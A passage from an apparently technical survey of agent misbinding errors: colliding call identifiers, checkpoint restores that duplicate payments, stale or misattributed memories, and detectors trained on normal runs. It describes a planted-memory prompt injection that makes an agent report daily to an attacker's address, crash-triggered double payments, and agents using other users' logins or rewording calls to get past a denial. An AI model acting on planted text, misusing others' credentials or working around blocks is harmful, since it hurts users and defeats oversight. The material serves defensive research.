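The tests were also narrow. They used only GPT-5.5 in LlamaIndex and two scenarios, covering all four types in file sharing but only wrong objects in email. Using one model is a fairly small limitation, because the gateway applies the same rule whatever the model attempts. A bigger one is that every legitimate action tested followed a fresh check, so the zero false refusals do not cover the reuse of stored results. Developers store results so that agents can reuse them, for instance when one agent passes its findings to another. A strict identifier check would block this reuse too unless someone had authorised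 the transfer.

It is also unclear why epochs stopped the wrong-object errors. If the approval of order 1837 is still current, its epoch matches, so the rule as described would allow an action on that order. Developers should therefore not rely on epochs alone to keep tasks separate.

Comparing only the object in the result with the object of the task is simpler but insufficient. A gateway that did this blocked wrong-object errors but let a repeated effect through in every trial. It also accepted the wrong action in all ten trials with a stale context and all ten with out-of-order results. The recorded final-state error rate for the last two error types was zero only because the researchers had reset the data before the final check.

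Results are more likely to arrive in the wrong order when an agent works on several tasks at once. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models by giving them two or three tasks together and delaying the tools' replies. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 38% of the task sets. Models often continued a task before the result they needed had arrived. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

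Atomix, the transaction system described earlier, enforces order by waiting for earlier work to finish. Mohammadi and colleagues track that work with a separate marker for each resource. An epoch check requires no waiting, but it detects the problem only after the agent has based an action on an outdated result.

### When identifiers collide

Zhi and colleagues cite two faults in released software as evidence that results do reach the wrong place. One was in the TypeScript library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the security advisory, explains how a reply could go to the wrong client:

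1. Client A sends its first request, which the library numbers 0. The server notes that the reply to request 0 should go to A.
2. Before the reply is ready, client B sends its own first request, also numbered 0. The server replaces its note, so that replies to request 0 now go to B.
3. The server finishes A's request, looks up number 0 and sends A's result to B.

B was waiting for a reply to request 0, so the result appears to match, and a call-identifier check that used these numbers would have accepted it. The identifiers have to be unique across every client that shares the connection, but starting a counter from zero for each client produces duplicates.

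The fault affected servers that handled several clients at once through a single shared connection object, but not servers that created new objects for every request. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as vulnerable. Version 1.26.0 stops with an error if a developer reuses the objects this way. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that older versions of mcp-handler, a package built on the library, accepted its faulty versions, which could make concurrent clients share login information as well as tool results. The advisories treat this as a data leak and do not describe an agent acting on another client's result.

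The other fault was in LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of one of the frameworks in ReplayBench. According to Zhi and colleagues, a production report from March 2026 describes saved state from one conversation contaminating another, which affected later tool calls. According to the report's title, this happened because concurrent runs shared a single agent. Users of the Python version have had a similar problem. One cause, according to the forum thread *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, was a list shared by two simultaneous runs, so output from one run could go to the other.

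### When a restored agent starts again

Identifiers can also fail because the agent creates a new one. Many frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state from which it can restart after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 with a unique reference number and then crashes. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the money again with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. The duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, and in none of ten trials without a restore.

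Tickets have a related weakness. Restoring a checkpoint that contains an unused ticket gives the agent that ticket again, even if the agent has used it since the checkpoint was saved. In a small test, a simulated approval service that checked only the ticket's signature accepted both attempts at reuse, while one that kept its own list of used tickets rejected every attempt. The record of what has already happened must therefore be kept outside the state that the framework restores. For the same reason, the harness should create the reference number and save it before the first attempt, rather than have the model write a new one each time.

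Zheng, Yang and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured an action would happen only once. They propose logging every irreversible action and having a second model judge whether a new call repeats a logged action, but they haven't built this.

The standard interface does not help much either. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. The standard's labels let a developer mark a tool as safe to call twice, but they do not provide a key that a service could use to recognise a repeated request. Developers have to add that protection to each tool separately.

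### Old results in the conversation

Some tool results are misbound within the conversation they belong to. *Agent with Checkpointer Reusing Tool Results in Continuing Conversations*, a forum post by juancarlos_la, describes an agent that fetched documents about one company and then used them to answer a question about another. The agent made no new call, so there was no identifier to compare. A ticket or epoch check would not have applied either, because answering a question changes no stored data. The agent used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models may be less prone to this error.

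The model has to judge whether it can reuse a tool result it has already read, or the harness has to remove old results. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested one part of that judgement, whether too much time has passed. They asked people whether an agent should answer from an earlier result or call the tool again, and compared their answers with the choices of 18 models. No model scored above 65%, where random guessing scores 50%, even when every message had a timestamp. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not people thought a new call was necessary. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect, but training on examples of people's choices greatly improved several small open models.

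## When a stored memory is safe to act on

Agents also act on facts from earlier sessions, which may be months old. Confirming every remembered address before using it would make an agent slow and tiresome, but an agent that never checked would eventually pay the wrong person. The five views differ on how much checking is worthwhile. The trade-off is clear with memory because an agent may use the same stored fact for something trivial one day and something irreversible the next.

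### How agents keep notes

A language model retains nothing between sessions by itself. The software around it keeps a store of notes and copies some of them into the model's input later:

1. **Writing.** A set of rules or a second model turns a conversation into short facts, such as "the standup with Alex is at 9:30".
2. **Indexing.** The software labels each fact with details such as whom it is about and when the agent learned it. Mem0, a commercial memory service, files each entry by user, agent, session and app, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). All entries share one physical store, and filters on the labels keep users apart.
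3. **Retrieval.** When a new request arrives, the software scores the stored facts against it and passes the best few to the model.

The score often combines two measures. Deng (2026), in *Entity-Collision*, uses

$$\text{score} = (1 - w)\,k + w\,c$$

where $k$ measures how well the words match, $c$ measures how close the two texts are in meaning, and $w$ sets the balance. Neither measure shows whether a fact is still true. An old meeting time and its replacement match a question about the meeting about equally well. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a system that retrieved a user's old count of 27 bird species and left out the later total of 32.

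Access to memory can be misdirected in three ways:

- The fact is out of date. In an example from Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, an assistant fills in 9:30 for the standup with Alex after the meeting has moved to 10:45.
- The fact is about a similar object. The assistant fills in the time of a standup with a different Alex. In a case from *EnSIMem* (2026), a question about what Melanie's children like can bring up Melanie's own hobbies.
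- The fact belongs to another user or task. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, describe an agent that is working for Bob, retrieves Alice's airline login and changes Alice's flight.

A replayed tool result can cause the same errors within a single task, but a bad memory lasts longer and can affect many tasks. An agent can also update the wrong memory, for example by saving one meeting's new time over the time of another.

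### Retiring old facts

The usual remedy for outdated facts is to replace them when the new fact arrives. Deng and Sinchaisri tested a version in which each changeable fact has a key, such as "Alex, standup time". A new value with the same key retires the old one, which stays in the history but is no longer retrieved. None of 1,200 test prompts then contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when the software ignored the keys. (The test deliberately revised 80% of the facts, so the problem would be smaller in most real stores.)

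Replacing outdated memories only works if the software recognises that two sentences are about the same thing. When it was deliberately made to miss 20% of updates, 37.0% of prompts contained an outdated value. When it was instead made to file 20% of updates under another fact's key, the current value was missing for 22.5% of queries. The second error is a misdirected write, and it is harder to notice because the correct fact is gone. In conversations without a ready-made list of keys, models recognised at most 6.2% of updates as belonging to an existing fact.

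In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) found a different obstacle in MemClaw, a live memory service that some of them had built. MemClaw correctly retired the old fact in all 90 cases where both versions reached the store. But its duplicate filter rejected 206 of 400 writes before the service could compare them, partly because "X is A" and "X is B" look almost identical.

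Giving a model both the old and the new version of a fact is risky. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements, told them that higher numbers were newer, and asked 74 questions. With the newest fact and three unrelated ones, two Qwen models answered every question correctly. When the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the older model and 87.8% for the newer. Both models are small, and the "new" facts were invented. They often contradicted general knowledge, for example by stating that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models may have favoured the older fact partly because it was true.

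Some facts go out of date without anyone explicitly contradicting them. For example, a user who once mentioned cycling to work every day may later report a broken leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such scenarios. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the questions correctly. When both remarks concerned the same attribute, such as the user's home city, the model recognised the old belief as outdated 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when the question took the old belief for granted. People usually take things for granted in this way when they give an agent instructions.

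Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that looks for memories affected by each new piece of information and marks them as stale. With the same underlying model, the prototype raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. *PACMI* (2026) similarly uses source records to trace which stored conclusions, such as restaurant suggestions or assumptions about a commute, need rechecking after a change.

### Letting the action decide

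Even a carefully maintained memory store will contain some wrong facts when the agent acts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that nobody can tell from a memory alone whether it needs checking. In their example, a user gave a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can use it to send printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

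Their system, AMV-Guard, examines each action that would change something:

1. It lists the facts that the action depends on. A language model proposes some, and rules based on the tool's public description add others. Sending a text message, for instance, depends on the contact's number and on the phone having a mobile connection.
2. It estimates the probability that each remembered fact is wrong, using features such as its age, its source and whether other records agree. A statistical model fitted to earlier cases turns these into a probability.
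3. It works out the expected loss from acting, given what would happen if a fact were wrong.
4. For each available check, it calculates whether the possible answers could lead to a better decision, and whether the improvement exceeds the cost. It runs the most valuable check, updates the probabilities and calculates again. If no single check is worthwhile, it considers pairs.
5. When no further check is worth its cost, it carries out the action if the remaining risk is acceptable and otherwise declines. If a check shows that a required fact is almost certainly false, it sends the evidence back to the agent, which can make a new plan.

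The fourth step is the expected value of a check. In the simplest case, a fact is wrong with probability $p$, acting on a wrong fact costs $\theta$, and declining costs $\kappa$. The best the agent can do without checking is

$$V(p) = \min(\theta p,\ \kappa)$$

A check costs $c$ and confirms the fact with probability $\pi$. Afterwards the probability that the fact is wrong is $p^+$ if the check confirmed it and $p^-$ if not. The check is worth

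$$V(p) - \big[\,c + \pi V(p^+) + (1-\pi) V(p^-)\,\big]$$

If the agent would do the same thing after either answer, the terms in $V$ cancel and only the cost of the check remains, so the check is a waste no matter how doubtful the memory is.

### A draft and two payments

Suppose an agent has an old email address for Alex Chen, with a 10% chance that it is now wrong. The agent can look Chen up in the company directory, which costs 1 unit and is right 95% of the time, or have someone phone Chen, which costs 6 and is always right. Declining the task costs 10. The agent might use the address for a draft that the user will read before sending, or for a payment through a service that identifies people by email address. With these invented numbers, the expected losses are:

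| Action | Loss if the address is wrong | Use it unchecked | Directory first | Phone first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2 | **0.2** | 1.2 | 6.2 | 10 |
| Small payment | 500 | 50 | **4.9** | 7 | 10 |
| Large payment | 5,000 | 500 | 11 | **7** | 10 |

For the draft, the agent should use the address without checking the directory. Even if the directory disagreed, the expected loss from drafting would be about 1.4, far less than the loss from declining, so the lookup wouldn't change the decision.

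For the small payment, the directory confirms the address with probability 0.86. When it does, the chance of an error is 0.6%, and the agent pays with an expected loss of 2.9. If the directory does not confirm the address, the agent declines and loses 10. Adding 1 for the lookup gives a total expected loss of $1 + 0.86 \times 2.9 + 0.14 \times 10 \approx 4.9$.

For the large payment, a confirmation from the directory would still leave an expected loss of 29, so the agent would decline whatever the directory showed. It should skip the directory and make the phone call or, if nobody can call, decline without checking. If only the directory is available, the agent should use the address unchecked when an error costs less than about 25, check it when an error costs between 25 and 1,520, and decline above that.

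A rule based only on the memory must treat all three actions the same way. The calculation is like the one for deciding whether to ask the user a question, except that the agent may have several sources to choose from. AMV-Guard adds two limits that the example leaves out. It won't act if the expected loss is above a set level or if the chance of serious harm is above 5%.

### What the tests found

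Wang and colleagues built 3,520 test cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with contacts, messages and phone settings, and kept 640 of them for the final test. In each case, an agent first learned some facts and stored them. The researchers then applied one of ten conditions without telling the agent. For example, they might leave the environment unchanged, change one important fact or an irrelevant one, or make the available checks unreliable. The agent then proposed an action from memory.

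They ran the 640 cases three times. The rates of harmful actions and of actions taken cover the 600 cases in which the proposed action made sense for the task:

| Policy | Harmful actions carried out | Average cost of checks | Cases with an action taken | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
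| AMV-Guard with a fixed set of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

The policy of checking everything still let harmful actions through, because it went ahead without accounting for how reliable the answers were. AMV-Guard acted in fewer than half of the cases, which was mostly appropriate because two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful. It carried out all of the safe ones. In 31.8% of cases a check showed that there was nothing left to do, and in 24.0% AMV-Guard declined to act.

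The version with fixed checks used the same probabilities and losses and was just as safe, so choosing each check based on the last answer only reduced the amount of checking, by a third. Safety depended more on the probabilities. With raw confidence scores instead of fitted probabilities, 65.8% of cases ended in a harmful action, almost as many as with no checks.

AMV-Guard also needs to consider pairs of checks. Without this step, it carried out only 17% of safe actions in the cases used for tuning. When an action depends on two doubtful facts, confirming only one may not make the action safe enough, so neither check seems worthwhile on its own.

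A further experiment kept the memory and the action the same and changed only the stakes. AMV-Guard ran checks in 0%, 15.8% and 62.8% of cases at low, medium and high stakes. At high stakes it carried out no harmful actions. At medium stakes it carried out harmful actions in 64.2% of cases, the same rate as a version that ignored the stakes. Setting the losses slightly too low will therefore let many errors through. A rule based only on the memory's age never ran a check at any level, and 66.4% of its high-stakes cases ended in harm. Simple expiry dates also depend on age alone, so they may have the same weakness.

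The results were weaker in AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps that Chen, Trivedi and colleagues used in their study of questions. Wang and colleagues ran 200 episodes per policy, with each of 100 tasks run once with correct memories and once with outdated ones. They transferred only the decision step and gave it one combined fact and one combined check per action.

| Policy | Harmful actions carried out | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
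|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Always check everything | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

AMV-Guard was nearly as safe as checking everything and completed far more tasks, but it blocked about 30% of the safe actions. The ToolSandbox results probably overstate how well the method works, because the final cases used the same kinds of hidden change as the cases used to train the probabilities. With unfamiliar tools or wording, AMV-Guard sometimes failed to list a fact that mattered, and 8 to 15% of cases ended in a harmful action.

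As with tracing an address to a directory, a check can also confirm a correct address for the wrong Alex.

### Whose memory it is

Labels that identify a memory's owner are meant to prevent the third kind of error. So et al. tested these labels in AppWorld with a store of 763 logins belonging to 99 users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved from this store included somebody else's login. Agents rarely used these logins. In 60 tasks with five notes each, DeepSeek's model acted in another person's account between 0 and 8 times, depending on how the notes were worded.

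The danger arose when the user's login was missing and the notes contained a single login with no owner named. Seven models then used the other person's login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each and changed that person's account in 4 to 15. Like the compiler at Tymshare, the agent had valid authority and applied it to the wrong object. Across the tests, 29 runs by three of the models passed the benchmark's official check while using another person's login. In one, the agent ignored a tag naming the login's owner and used the owner's saved card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for.

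Writing the owner's name into the sentence, as in "Earlier session for Norman: logged into Gmail", reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs. Small differences in wording mattered a lot:

| Change to an unlabelled login | DeepSeek Flash, misuse in 35 runs | Claude Sonnet 5, misuse in 35 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| Owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Instruction to use only the user's own logins | 13 | 25 |
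| Owner's name in a field at the start | 4 | 3 |

The labels help only if they are correct. When So and colleagues wrongly named the current user as the owner in that field at the start, the two models misused the login in 32 and 30 runs. They therefore recommend that the software take the owner from the authenticated session when it writes the note. They treat the label as a second layer behind separate stores for each user, the only arrangement they tested that kept other people's logins out of the prompt altogether.

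Software can also enforce the labels, so that the model never sees another user's notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic users in which separate stores, a filter on the owner label, and an ownership check on the retrieved notes each blocked leaks between users.

Such a filter has to cover every route to the data, or agents can get around it, as coding agents got around path checks by switching tools. Margalit and colleagues found that MemClaw identified the agent making a request but ignored that identity when the agent asked for a memory by its identifier, so an agent could read another team's notes without permission. The operators fixed this the next day, and all 36 forbidden requests in a repeat test failed. Of 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 returned another team's note. The search test used a credential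 valid for the whole organisation and specified the team only as a search filter, so it shows a weak filter more than a failure to identify the agent.

### Planted memories

An attacker can use memory to misdirect an agent long after the first contact. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, trace an example through the code of OpenClaw, the assistant that earlier deleted a user's emails:

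1. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health check" that contains a web address under the attacker's control.
2. The agent summarises the email in its memory, including the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address every day.

The owner asked for the job, so checking who gave the instruction reveals no problem. The memory isn't stale either, and comparing it with the original email would only turn up the same attacker's address.

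*Plant, Persist, Trigger (2026)* found that agents that usually resisted prompt injection within a single request remained vulnerable to this delayed form, in which the planted text persists in the conversation, in memory or in a reusable skill. Skills were the most vulnerable of the three.

The natural defence is to record each note's source, so that a note that began as a stranger's email can keep that label. Keeping such records seems practical. In MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues reconstructed all 50 chains of four linked notes, with the correct writer at every step. Maloyan and Namiot have specified a way to use such records to stop attacks, but have not yet measured how well it works. Their design uses labels that follow untrusted data, like Agenra's, and requires the owner's one-time approval for any consequential action that depends on such data.

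The proof that this works depends on seven assumptions about the surrounding software, including that it records every read and write. The working code does this recording at five of the ten points where it is needed. The approvals could also become a burden, because the design treats everything the model has read in a session as a possible influence on its next action. A single untrusted email could therefore lead to a request for approval before every later message, payment or scheduled job.

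Removing a planted memory is a separate problem, because the repair must delete it and keep the useful notes. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests whether a repair does both, and traces each planted rule from when the agent stores it to any disclosure that results.

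## What varying behaviour does to detection

Some detection methods depend on what an agent usually does. Agent-Sentry learns from recorded runs which origins are normal for each kind of action, and developers often trust an agent because it has passed a set of tests. Both approaches assume that the agent will keep behaving much as it did in those runs or tests. A token that covers only staging works without this assumption, because it fails on a production volume no matter why the agent tries to use it there. This difference matters more when an agent's behaviour varies widely for the same request.

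### Why the same request leads to different actions

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then normally draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature setting, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a four-token example in which the most likely token has a 64% chance of being drawn at temperature 1 and an 87% chance at 0.5.

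Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small difference between runs can grow. In Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a customer support agent looks up an order in one run and escalates the case in another, and a data agent's query sometimes includes pending records as well as active ones. Later calls then build on the result.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so it should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a Qwen model at this setting answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

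The cause was rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. One customer's result therefore depends on how busy the server is, and a tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally probable. When the lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. The lab's fix works within one type of graphics processor, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gives identical results across several,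 but customers of a hosted model usually can't control whether the provider uses either method.

Behaviour can also vary for reasons outside the model's arithmetic. The provider may update the model. The harness may retrieve different memories or offer different tools, and a live database or web page may have changed since the last run. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable but can't stop a database row from changing.

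*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the variation that comes from the model alone. Six models, all from 2025 or earlier, did 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. For ambiguous requests, the similarity of arguments fell to 0.52.

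Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless because, unlike variation in the choice of tools, it did not predict failure. That conclusion doesn't extend to targets, because the measure gives every argument equal weight, including search phrases and the wording of messages, which can differ without consequence. One wrong recipient would hardly change the average.

### What a few clean runs can show

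A failure that depends on chance is hard to reproduce. If an agent picks the wrong database in one run out of 20, an investigator needs 59 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the error again. Good behaviour can be just as hard to reproduce. Anthropic's research model stopped when it found that its target was a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

Developers more often have the opposite problem, a series of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at one-sided 95% confidence is the one at which such a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

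$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten runs this gives $1 - 0.05^{0.1} \approx 0.26$.

| Clean runs, no failures | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a long series of runs produces no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The two coding products that lost no data in six sessions of the shared-database experiment could, taken together, still lose data in up to 39% of sessions. In ReplayBench, one model made no wrong-object errors in ten trials, but its error rate was 7% after thirty. If its true rate is 7%, it would make no errors in ten trials nearly half the time.

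A small sample can easily miss a rare branch. In the Feynman test, 8 of the 1,000 texts said "New York City", or 0.8%. Ten runs would miss a branch that rare 92% of the time, and 300 runs would still miss it 9% of the time. The wording of a birthplace does no harm, but an agent's choice between two storage volumes could depend on an equally close call.

The formula also assumes independent runs, but test runs often share a cause of success or failure. Suppose a developer runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no failures. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 30, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Running one task 300 times gives a good estimate of the failure rate on that task but very little information about other tasks.

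Many studies run each task once because repetition is expensive. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), on agents that fix software bugs, acknowledges that chance may have decided individual results in its main experiment, and repeats part of the experiment to see how much the results change. Studies also often report zero as a main result. AgentSentry, the system that re-runs a pending action without the suspicious instructions, recorded no successful attack, and Zhang and colleagues carefully describe this as no *observed* success.

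### Learning what is normal

A detector trained on past runs can work only if an agent's behaviour has some regularity, and it does. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, had three recent models carry out 77 tasks three times each. They recorded the commands, files and network hosts from the operating system, so the record included whatever the agent's scripts did. For each of these three kinds of resource, they compared two runs $a$ and $b$ by

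$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_r \min\big(p_a(r),\, p_b(r)\big)}{\sum_r \max\big(p_a(r),\, p_b(r)\big)}$$

where $p_a(r)$ is the share of run $a$'s activity that involved resource $r$. The overall similarity is the average over the three kinds. With GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of one task scored 0.60 on average, and sets that mixed in runs of a very different task scored 0.30. Across all three models, the repeated runs were the more similar in 92.2% of comparisons.

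A score of 0.60 still allows large legitimate differences. One task was to find fabricated references in a bibliography. Three runs with GLM-5.3-Flash all passed the tests, but in one of them the agent searched Bing and DuckDuckGo and tried a script that it had ignored in the other two. That run's commands had a similarity of only 0.36 to those in either of the others. A detector based on the usual route would probably have flagged that run.

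A misdirected run can also look almost identical to a correct one. In an invented example, two runs use the same commands and hosts, and each opens ten files equally often. In the second run, the agent edits version 3 of the launch plan when the user meant version 4. The other nine files match, so the similarity for files is $0.9/1.1 \approx 0.82$, and the overall similarity is 0.94. Two correct runs usually score much lower. Comparing whole runs can reveal an agent doing a different job, but it is poorly suited to finding one that does the right job on the wrong file.

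Results for trained detectors vary just as widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several that look for attacks in recorded runs. One reached an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) above 0.94, but someone had to supply labelled templates for each scenario. Another detected up to 98% of failures, and a third flagged 66.7% of harmless data. The detectors used different data, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

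Agent-Sentry allows a cleaner comparison because the same detector ran on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. On the unfamiliar ones, the share of legitimate runs it allowed fell to 64.4% with the learned classifier, and from 89.3% to 79.1% with the hand-written tests. Sequeira and Iqbal attribute this both to requests that left every detail to an untrusted file and to sequences of tools that were missing from the training runs, which the system treated as anomalies. They suggest adding newly observed runs at regular intervals. That helps if somebody checks the new runs first, since any misdirected run that went unnoticed would otherwise become part of the detector's baseline for normal behaviour.

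The baseline also goes out of date. The possible steps in ordinary business software are fairly stable, but *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) points out that the tools, roles and skills available to agents change during use. Short tasks also make behaviour harder to model. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) treats AgentDojo's runs of three to five calls as too short for this, and joins them into longer sessions. It measures detection at a 5% false alarm rate per event. At that rate, a detector that judged each call independently would raise at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless 20-call sessions.

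### When a restored agent writes a new request

In the earlier example, which Zheng and colleagues use to motivate their design ACRFence, an agent pays Bob twice because its varying behaviour defeats a check that works well for ordinary programs. The restored agent writes a new reference number, so the bank doesn't recognise the payment as a repeat. Bob can also cause this deliberately. If the agent asks a service that Bob controls for a receipt after paying, the service can send a malformed reply that crashes the agent and triggers the restore.

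The bank's protection works only if a program sends the same request when it retries. Conventional software can do that by saving the number or computing it the same way again. A model writes the request anew each time, and Zheng and colleagues argue that even temperature 0 doesn't prevent differences, because of the rounding effects described above. Bob can cause another crash after the second payment and collect a third. An auditor would find the repeated payments hard to notice, since each has its own reference and looks legitimate by itself.

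Their simulated bank test, described earlier, produced a duplicate in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without. By the formula above, the true rate is at least 74% with a restore and at most 26% without one. Ten runs of each kind are therefore plenty to show that restoring caused the duplicates, but far too few to show that duplicates never occur without a restore. All twenty runs also used the same model in the same product.

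A restored approval can send an action to a different target. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the agent deletes it, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. A service that keeps no list of used approvals would delete that data too.

Varying wording is only half of the explanation, and the other half is that the framework runs a completed step again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with fixed sequences of steps and no model. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated completed work after a forced shutdown, and CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. A bank would catch a repeated payment if it carried the same reference number, but not if a model had written a new one.

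Khan found related faults in how frameworks handle a person's approval. If several processes resumed the same paused task at once, the approved action usually ran once per process, so one approval could release several payments. When someone returned to a LangGraph approval and gave a different answer, the framework stored the new answer but never used it. Khan repaired the first fault by making each process claim the approval in a shared store before acting. The first process to claim it proceeds, and the store rejects the others.

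### One form for equivalent calls

The obvious remedy is to compare what two calls mean rather than how the model wrote them. Software first converts each call to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing all equivalent versions. It might put the fields in a fixed order, replace "Bob" and "bob" with the same account number, and write both "500" and "500.00" as 50,000 cents. It can then compare these forms directly or compare their hashes. Hashing the original text would not work, because one extra space changes the hash.

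Maloyan and Namiot use such a form in their design for stopping planted memories. They compute a digest

$$\delta = H(\text{kind},\ \text{inputs},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{target},\ \text{device})$$

where $H$ is a hash function and the inputs are a sorted list of everything that may have influenced the call. The software fills in default values and resolves alternative names before it computes the digest, so two spellings of the same action match. The owner approves one digest for one use. If the agent changes the recipient, the digest changes and the approval no longer applies.

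That is a strict test, which suits approvals. An agent that reads one more email before making the same payment gets a different digest and needs a new approval. The test is less suitable for finding duplicates, because the list of inputs may differ after a restore, and the reference number will differ if the model writes a new one.

Somebody therefore has to decide which differences count. If the comparison includes the reference number, Bob gets paid twice, but if it leaves the number out, the software may reject a second $500 payment that the user does owe him. The software can't tell a repeated payment from a new one by the amount and recipient alone, but it can by a label for the step in the task, such as "March rent", if the harness keeps that label outside the checkpoint.

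ACRFence would leave this decision to a second model, which compares the new call with a log of irreversible actions. It is meant to ignore fields such as timestamps and pay attention to amounts and recipients, with three possible results:

- If the call repeats an earlier action, the agent gets the recorded reply and nothing happens outside.
- If the call differs in substance, for instance in its recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
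- If the call reuses a spent credential, the agent learns this before the call goes out.

This avoids writing rules for every tool, and the model only has to run after a restore. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or an attacker could mislead it, and its accuracy remains untested.

### Recording decisions

Another way to avoid a differently worded request is to reuse the model's earlier responses. Khan describes Crab, which restores an agent's working environment after a crash and supplies these responses from a cache, so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions. If the cached response includes the transfer, the bank receives the original reference number and its protection works as intended. The cache only contains responses from before the crash, and a recorded decision may no longer suit the situation. An agent that reuses yesterday's choice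 of file needs to check for changes, as it would if it had waited a day to act.

Recordings are also useful for testing detectors. Sequeira and Iqbal evaluated every version of Agent-Sentry on the same recorded runs, because new runs would have differed and they could not have told whether a change in results came from the detector or the agent. But a recorded agent can't react to being blocked. In a test of AGATE, the detector that matches pieces of text, an agent rewrote its arguments after a denial and the next call went through, whereas a replay would have counted the denial as a success.

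### Whether deterministic checks escape the problem

Making every run identical may be unnecessary. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only if they affect the process around the model. The same reasoning applies to a check on each proposed call. If a payment may go only to a known payee, the check needs the payee's account number but not the sentence, plan or random draw that produced it.

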